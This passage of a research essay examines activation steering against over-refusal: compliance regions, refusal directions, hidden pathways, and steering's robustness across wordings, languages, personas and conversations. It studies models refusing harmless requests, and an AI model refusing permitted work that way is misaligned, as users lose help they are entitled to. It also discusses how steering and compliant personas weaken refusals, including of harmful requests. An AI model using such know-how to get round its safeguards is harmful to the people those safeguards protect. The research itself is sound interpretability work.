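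Tracing how a steering vector changes the reply is another way to test the region account. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this for refusal in three chat models. They steered every token of the prompt and reply, then blocked different parts of the effect.

Attention does two things that steering could alter. It assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, which determine how much it draws on each, and it brings in information from them. Leaving out a normalization step, the output of one attention head is

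Σⱼ aⱼ W hⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation of token j, W is a matrix that selects what to bring in, and the weights aⱼ add up to 1. If steering adds αv to every activation and leaves the weights alone, the output becomes

Σⱼ aⱼ W(hⱼ + αv) = Σⱼ aⱼ W hⱼ + αWv

The extra term αWv is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. For example, attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two tokens give 0.7αWv + 0.3αWv = αWv, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same sum. Steering could therefore work without changing the attention weights.

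Cheng and colleagues tested this by steering models towards refusal on 100 harmless requests that the models normally answer. To block changes in the attention weights, they saved those from an unsteered run on the same text and used them in the steered run. The table gives the share of requests that the model still did not refuse, so a high figure means that the blocked part was important to the steering's effect.

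| Blocked part of the steering effect | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Changes in attention weights | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Changes in what attention brings in | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| The vector's direct effect on what attention brings in | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Steering worked nearly as well when the attention weights were kept at their original values. It mostly changed the information that attention brings in, but also acted through the MLPs, whose role Cheng and colleagues did not examine closely. They studied only refusal and steered at one layer in each model, so the results may differ for other behaviours and layers.

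Steering every token makes it hard to tell whether entering the region causes compliance. The last template marker receives the vector directly and again through attention to the earlier tokens. Its activation might therefore land in the compliance region as a by-product, while the changes at the other tokens cause much of the compliance. Researchers could test this by steering only the marker. If the model then answered the Python question, the changed activation at that position would be sufficient for compliance in that context. Finlayson and colleagues produced a refusal by steering a single token of a reply, but nobody has shown on a useful scale that steering a single token can overcome over-refusal.

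Cheng and colleagues also compared a difference-in-means vector with two vectors trained to produce the desired replies. In Gemma and Llama, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, so they moved activations in quite different directions, but they acted through much the same later parts of the model. For each vector, about a tenth of the connections between components recovered 85% of its effect on the next-token scores. These sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others.

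This could explain why vectors that leave activations in different places, as Kazei's did, can produce similar replies. It could also explain why 20 requests in the invented table missed the region but still got an answer. A region fitted a few layers later might include those requests' activations, although Cheng and colleagues compared connections, not positions.

### Right answers by an unusual route

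The 120 requests that landed in the region and got an answer are also weaker evidence of causation than they seem. Grant and colleagues warn that an intervention can activate hidden pathways, parts of a network that ordinary inputs never use, and still produce the expected output. The steered model might therefore explain how to stop the Python process through a mechanism unrelated to the one it normally uses to answer programming questions.

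Researchers usually can't tell when this has happened, because they don't know the correct explanation of a model's behaviour. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and activated only when an intervention pushed later activations outside their normal range. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions depended on them.

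Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural activations could identify which interventions had used an added pathway, among those that gave the intended answer. The tasks were harmless, such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, or "he" or "she" to match a person. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because the interventions that used an added pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. On the agreement task, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62.

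A landing test at the steered layer would therefore have missed the problem. Liu and Chen's own test examines the later layers. They record the usual range of each later neuron in unsteered runs with the same answer, then repeat the intervention while holding every neuron within its range. If D is the model's preference for the answer and D′ is the preference that remains, the contribution of unusual activity is

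max(0, D − D′) / typical D

Suppose steering gives a preference of 3, holding the neurons in range reduces it to 0.5, and the typical preference in unsteered runs is 4. The contribution is (3 − 0.5) / 4, or about 0.63, so the answer depended heavily on activity that ordinary prompts do not produce.

The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

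The experiments with added pathways show that the problem can occur, but they don't show that it is common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did for one method on the agreement task, but that method searched for ways to succeed without using the normal direction. None of these experiments involved refusal. Researchers could adapt the test to over-refusal by recording the later neurons' ranges on harmless requests that the model answers, then checking whether steering still produces answers when those neurons are kept within their recorded ranges.

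### Text that counteracts steering

Yang and colleagues found that when one model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning could rebuild the refusal signal and partly counteract steering.

If a model's reasoning about the Python question says that killing is harmful, that remark stays in the context even when steering moves the activation just before the answer into the compliance region. Every token of the answer can draw on the remark, so it can still lead to a refusal. Steering that begins earlier can change the reasoning itself, and the changed text may then help produce compliance. Researchers should therefore record separately whether the activation is in the region at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning.

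Models can also resist steering partway through an ordinary reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics while asking them to explain everyday subjects. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began an explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, mostly on topic, although the steering was still active.

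That model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, so the off-topic text seems to prompt much of this behaviour. But on-topic text after the restart explained only about half of the improvement.

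These recoveries are rare and do not involve refusal, but they show that a steered model can change course after its first few tokens. A model steered away from over-refusal could likewise start explaining how to stop the Python process, then object to the word "kill". That request belongs in the landing table with those that landed without an answer, but a researcher who judged only the opening of the reply would count it as answered.

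## Whether the region holds for varied prompts

Researchers usually fit a compliance region to short questions in one format, but users ask the Python question in many ways. They rephrase it, ask it in Greek, or raise it after an hour of debugging, sometimes under a system prompt that urges caution. For each kind of prompt, a researcher has to check three things:

1. Does the fitted region still separate activations that lead to answers from those that lead to refusals?
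2. Does the same steering still move refused activations into the region?
3. Does moving them there still change the reply?

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a researcher tests one region and one steering vector on four sets of harmless requests and gets these results (invented for this example).

| Requests | Answered without steering: inside the region | Refused without steering: inside the region | Refused, then steered: inside the region | Refused, then steered: answered |
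|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 95% | 10% | 80% | 75% |
| New topics | 94% | 11% | 45% | 42% |
| Cautious system prompt | 93% | 12% | 79% | 25% |
| Greek | 40% | 8% | 38% | 74% |

On new topics, the region still separates answered requests from refused ones, but steering reaches it much less often, so the researcher needs a better vector or a different steering strength. Under the cautious system prompt, steering reaches the region as often as before, but the model usually refuses, probably because of something else in the context.

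The region contains only 40% of the Greek requests that the model answers without steering, so it no longer covers compliance in that format. The 38% landing rate for Greek therefore does not show whether steering failed.

Before interpreting a landing rate, researchers should check that the region still separates answered requests from refused ones, using unsteered activations from prompts in the same format.

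### A test with varied prompts

The table lists ways to vary the test, starting from "How do I kill a Python process?"

| What changes | New version |
|---|---|
| Wording | "My Python script has hung. How do I kill it?" |
| Language | The same question in Greek or Chinese |
| Topic | "How do I kill the weeds in my drive?" |
| Kind of refusal | A harmless question that the model declines by claiming it lacks the ability or the information |
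| System prompt | None, an ordinary one, or one that urges caution |
| Conversation length | The same question at the start, or after 5 or 20 exchanges about programming |

Testing every combination of five wordings, four languages, three system prompts and three conversation lengths would take 180 versions of each request. With 40 requests and 20 sampled replies to each version, someone would have to judge 144,000 replies. Changing one thing at a time takes only 12 versions (five wordings, three more languages, two more system prompts and two more lengths), or 9,600 replies. This smaller design can miss combinations that fail even though each change causes no failure on its own, so a few randomly chosen combinations are worth adding.

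All versions of a request should go in the same data split, and some kinds of variation should be kept out of the fitting data. *EmoRSS*, the study of emotional wording, does both. It uses half of its 512 requests for fitting and the other half for testing. It also has six families of emotional expression with eight templates each, and reserves two templates from each family for the test.

The test needs harmless requests that the model already answers, as well as those it refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma at the highest strength, several of their 11 refusal directions made it refuse every harmful request, but also every harmless one. Those directions would have scored perfectly on a test with only harmful requests. Steering away from refusal could instead make the model answer harmful requests, so the test also needs harmful requests that the model should continue to refuse.

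The method of judging replies also needs checking on each kind of prompt. Joad and colleagues compared a classifier with three human readers on replies to XSTest. The classifier agreed with the readers on 96.3% of the replies where they were unanimous, but it agreed with the majority on only 89.5% of all replies. In one disputed case, the prompt asked where to take a friend for dinner. The model asked what food the friend liked, and the classifier called this a refusal. Vague requests will produce more replies like that, so an apparent fall in compliance may come from errors in judging.

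### What an average landing rate hides

Suppose a researcher writes 40 requests in five wordings each and steers all 200. If 90% of the activations land in the region, 20 miss it. Those 20 misses could fall in very different places:

- If four requests miss in all five wordings, the other 36 always land. That is 90% of requests.
- If 20 requests each miss in one wording, only the other 20 always land. That is 50% of requests.
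- If each wording has an independent 10% chance of missing, the expected share of requests that always land is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The average is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Misses concentrated in four requests suggest that something about those requests, perhaps their subject, prevents steering from moving them into the region. Scattered misses suggest that steering is sensitive to wording, which is worse for users because half the requests would have some phrasing that fails. Researchers should report both the average and the share of requests that land in the region in every wording.

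Concentrated misses also make the average landing rate less certain. If the wordings of a request always land or miss together, the 95% interval around the 90% rate is about ±9 percentage points, compared with about ±4 if all 200 activations were independent. Adding requests would narrow this interval more than adding wordings.

### Kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues checked whether the differences between their 11 refusal directions could come from small samples. When they drew new sets of 32 prompts from one category, the resulting directions almost always had a cosine similarity above 0.95. That is much higher than is typical between categories, so small samples can't explain the differences.

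Topic is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because every category included prompts on many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to keep their subject but elicit a different kind of refusal. In the clearest case, steering with a direction computed from the rewritten prompts increased refusals citing the model's own limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites moved the count from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could easily be chance, and two did not raise it.

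The directions differ but affect refusal rates similarly. For six of the directions, the table gives the share of harmless prompts that Gemma 2 9B refused as steering became stronger. All the steering vectors had the same length before scaling, so the strengths are comparable.

| Source of the refusal direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
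| Unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest | 24% | 65% | 96% | 98% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 22% | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

At strength 100 the directions look almost interchangeable, but at 60 their refusal rates range from 47% to 100%. Some of this difference arises because refusals increase faster with strength for some directions than for others. The crime direction at strength 30 and the direction for requests that treat the model as a person at strength 60 both made the model refuse 66% of harmless prompts, and 98% and 100% of harmful ones, respectively. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions share one trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

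This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model already refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts at the lowest strength, so the rate had little room to vary. The figures at strength 10 are also odd. The unsteered model refuses half of the harmless prompts in the test by design, yet the reported rate after gentle steering towards refusal is only 20% to 29%.

The experiments also pushed models towards refusal, but correcting over-refusal means pushing them away from it, and the kinds of refusal look less alike in that direction. With its safety refusals weakened, Gemma still declined 34% to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. Getting a model to stop refusing may therefore depend on why it refused, even if pushing in many different directions may easily make it refuse.

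### Over-refusal may have its own direction

The XSTest direction in that table is labelled the over-refusal direction, but it contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones. For the Python question, it is more useful to compare harmless prompts that the model refused with those it answered.

In an appendix, Joad and colleagues compared the main refusal direction, computed from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, with the difference between refused and answered harmless prompts. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.10, an angle of about 84 degrees. When they replaced the main refusal direction with one built from XSTest, the similarity was 0.39.

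Such low similarities limit how much closer the main direction can bring the two groups of harmless prompts. Suppose the average refused activation is 1 unit from the average answered one. With a cosine similarity of 0.10, the best possible push along the main direction leaves the averages

√(1 − 0.10²) ≈ 0.995

units apart. With a similarity of 0.39, they would still be about 0.92 units apart. The steered activations would miss to one side, like activation C in the two-entry example.

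Yet SCANS, which steers along a harmful-minus-benign vector, made models answer most of the harmless questions they had refused. It used other models, but the two results together suggest that steering can overcome over-refusal without moving activations into the region occupied by ordinary answered requests. Alternatively, most of the remaining distance may have no effect on the reply. Refused harmless prompts tend to contain violent words, and this difference in vocabulary could account for much of the distance. Fitting a region to answered prompts with similar vocabulary would help decide between these explanations.

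The over-refusal direction also varied with the source of the prompts. Joad and colleagues computed one from 23 refused harmless questions in XSTest. Its cosine similarity to over-refusal directions from a larger training set averaged about 0.15, while its similarity to the main refusal direction was about 0.53. An estimate from only 23 questions is noisy, but the noise should have weakened both similarities. Maskey, Dras and Naseem also reported that over-refusal directions vary with the task. A vector fitted to one collection of over-refused questions may therefore work poorly on another, even when the model and layer are the same.

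### How many directions control refusal

To address the variety of refusals, Wang and colleagues ask how many directions are needed to control them. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if t directions are enough to both produce and suppress it, fewer do worse, and more add almost nothing. They tested one, two, three and five directions in a Llama and a Qwen model, and counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent.

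By this measure, one direction was enough for safety refusals, but five were not enough for instructed refusals. Removing the five directions left the instructed refusals largely in place in Llama. In Qwen, it changed them but made many replies incoherent, so the directions probably also carried information needed for other purposes.

The directions for instructed refusals came from the last token of a finished reply, and Ye and colleagues found that activations from that position steer poorly. But the directions for safety refusals, which came from the end of the prompt, also did little to suppress instructed refusals. This fits the finding in Gemma that weakening safety refusals left other kinds of refusal intact.

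It may seem contradictory that one direction is enough to control safety refusal when other researchers have found many. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe concept cones, which are sets of directions that all control refusal. If p and q are two such directions, the cone contains every combination

a p + b q, with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

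For example, if p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), the cone includes (1, 1) and (3, 1) but not (1, −1), which points away from q.

The findings are compatible because several directions can exist even if control needs only one. Any single direction in the cone could be enough, and adding a second might not improve control further. Wang and colleagues themselves found that different directions gave comparable control.

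If a cone of directions controls refusal, it is harder to test whether steering lands in the compliance region. A 4-unit push from (0, 0) ends at (4, 0) along p and at (0, 4) along q, and these end points are about 5.7 units apart. If both pushes cause refusal, the refusal region is at least that wide. If the reverse pushes both cause compliance, the compliance region is also at least that wide, and an ellipse fitted around ordinary answered prompts could miss the end points of both reverse pushes.

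### Emotional wording

*EmoRSS* tests the effect of adding a statement about the user's feelings before an otherwise unchanged request. The statement raised over-refusal from 17.19% to 21.35% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% in Qwen3 8B. The test had only 128 harmless requests, so the increase in Llama amounts to a handful of replies, but the increase in Qwen is large.

Emotional wording moved the average activation towards refusal along a direction fitted to plain requests, and made the model more likely to begin its reply like a refusal. So the direction still tracks something relevant in emotional requests. But a shift in the average doesn't show that the direction can separate individual emotional requests the model refuses from those it complies with, as a compliance region would have to.

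The method measures the average shift that emotional wording causes in a set of refusal-related features, then subtracts it. Subtracting it once had little effect, though it should have removed the extra refusals if the shift were their whole cause. The headline rates give three datasets equal weight, but without steering, the rates for the separate datasets correspond to 25 refusals out of 128 in Llama and 27 in Qwen. The corresponding counts are 24 and 23 after one subtraction, and 25 and 27 after a random shift of the same length.

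In the main results, subtracting 20 times the shift in Llama and 10 times the shift in Qwen cut the refusals to 10 in each model, with little or no increase in compliance with harmful requests. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.4% to 60.3% in Llama but fell from 65.0% to 61.5% in Qwen.

Such a large multiple makes it unlikely that steering returns activations to where they would have been without the emotional wording. If s is the average shift, an emotional request starts at about plain + s. Subtracting 20s leaves it at

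plain + s − 20s = plain − 19s

which is 19 shifts past the plain version on the other side. In Llama, the steered model also refused fewer emotional requests than the unsteered model refused plain ones. The steering seems to have reduced refusal in general, and its success is not evidence that the activations landed among those of plain requests.

Some emotional requests received sympathy but no answer, which a count of refusals might miss. *EmoRSS* therefore also reports how many replies addressed the request. Steering raised that number from 98 to 112 out of 128 in Llama and from 110 to 119 in Qwen.

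### System prompts, personas and long conversations

A system prompt can make a model refuse harmless requests it would otherwise answer, as Llama 2's original one did. The prompt stays in the context even when steering moves the activation into the compliance region, so it could still cause a refusal. A researcher could test this by steering the activation for the same question to the same point with and without the system prompt. If the model answers in one case and refuses in the other, the region has to be fitted separately for each system prompt, or at least tested under each.

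Personas may cause a similar problem. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a compliant persona sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests in two chat models, apparently by affecting whether late layers express a refusal. If personas affect over-refusal in the same way, a landing test at a middle layer could give the same result under two personas even though the replies differ. The researcher would then need another test at a later layer.

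In a long conversation, the context includes the model's earlier replies. If the model has refused twice, those refusals can influence its next reply, much as reasoning text counteracted steering in the model that Yang and colleagues studied. If steering has been active throughout, the stored activations from earlier turns also carry its effects.

A researcher could separate the effect of the earlier turns' words from the effect of steering during those turns by fixing their text and asking the same final question in two runs. The researcher would steer from the start of the conversation in one run and only from the final question in the other. Since the words are identical, any difference between the replies, beyond random variation, must come from steering the earlier turns.

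Landing rates should also be reported turn by turn, because small failure rates accumulate over a conversation. If steering lands in 95% of turns and the misses are independent, about 36% of 20-turn conversations (0.95²⁰) will have no misses.

### Prompts that fall between clusters

Even when steering works on varied prompts, it may move activations to different places. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors computed from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy with the others. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to change replies, but one fitted region might contain the end points from some prompt types and exclude those from others.

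Pooling varied prompts into one vector can also steer activations into a gap between clusters of answered requests, as Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) illustrate with a diagram in *Kernelized Activation Steering*. Suppose refused requests are centred on (2, 0), while answered requests form two equal clusters around (6, 4) and (6, −4). The answered average is (6, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 0). Adding this vector moves the typical refused activation to (6, 0), halfway between the clusters, where there may be no answered requests. Changing the steering strength doesn't help, because the vector never changes the second coordinate. Abdullaev and colleagues propose giving more weight to nearby examples, so that each activation moves towards the closer cluster.

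The diagram shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It could plausibly happen across languages, since English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins in the examples Finlayson and colleagues mapped. If answered requests in English and Chinese form separate clusters, a researcher should count how often steering lands in each one.

It would also help to know, before steering, whether a new prompt resembles the ones used for fitting. AlphaSteer suggests a way to check. To leave benign prompts alone, it computes its steering so that activations barely move if they lie in the directions occupied by its benign examples. The protection extends to a new benign prompt only as far as that prompt's activation lies in the same directions. The covered share of an activation h is

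coverage = ‖Qh‖² / ‖h‖²

where Q keeps the part of h that lies in the directions of the examples and removes the rest. If h = (3, 4) and the examples occupy only the first entry, then Qh = (3, 0) and coverage is 9/25, or 36%. AlphaSteer's steering could still move this prompt through the uncovered part.

Low coverage can be a sign that a compliance region may not apply to a new language or format. Coverage can't replace a landing test, because it doesn't depend on an activation's length. The activation (30, 40) has the same coverage as (3, 4) but is ten times as long. High coverage also doesn't mean that the model will answer, since activations from refused and answered prompts can lie in the same directions.

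### What predicts reliable steering

An average can hide cases where steering fails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* discusses an earlier paper, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which found that reliability depended strongly on the behaviour and the dataset, and that steering often failed to carry over when the prompts changed. On some inputs, steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

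The thesis looked for properties of the training activations that predict these failures, using 36 sets of two-choice questions. One useful predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector v and the differences dᵢ from individual pairs of examples:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(v, dᵢ)

If two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (3, 6) and (3, −6), the steering vector is still (3, 0), but the cosine similarity falls to about 0.45, so the vector describes both pairs poorly.

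Bhattarai and Alhanai found that agreement predicted steerability nearly as well as their signal-to-noise ratio did. Across models, the correlation with steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 for agreement and from 0.69 to 0.82 for the ratio. A measure of how many dimensions the differences varied in was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39. So whether the pairs share a clear common direction matters more for steerability than how many dimensions they vary in.

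These predictors are less informative about how reliably steering works on each prompt, because steerability is an average over prompts. If steering raises the model's preference for the desired answer at a rate of 3 on one prompt and lowers it at a rate of 1 on another, the average is the same as if it rose at a rate of 1 on both. Both studies also used questions with fixed answers, so the model could not evade the question or produce gibberish.

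Neither measure requires steered replies, so a researcher could compute both for each new wording, language or system prompt before running the full test. Low agreement in Greek, for instance, would be a reason to fit a separate vector for Greek requests. High agreement would be less conclusive, because even the signal-to-noise ratio, the best predictor overall, left about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained.
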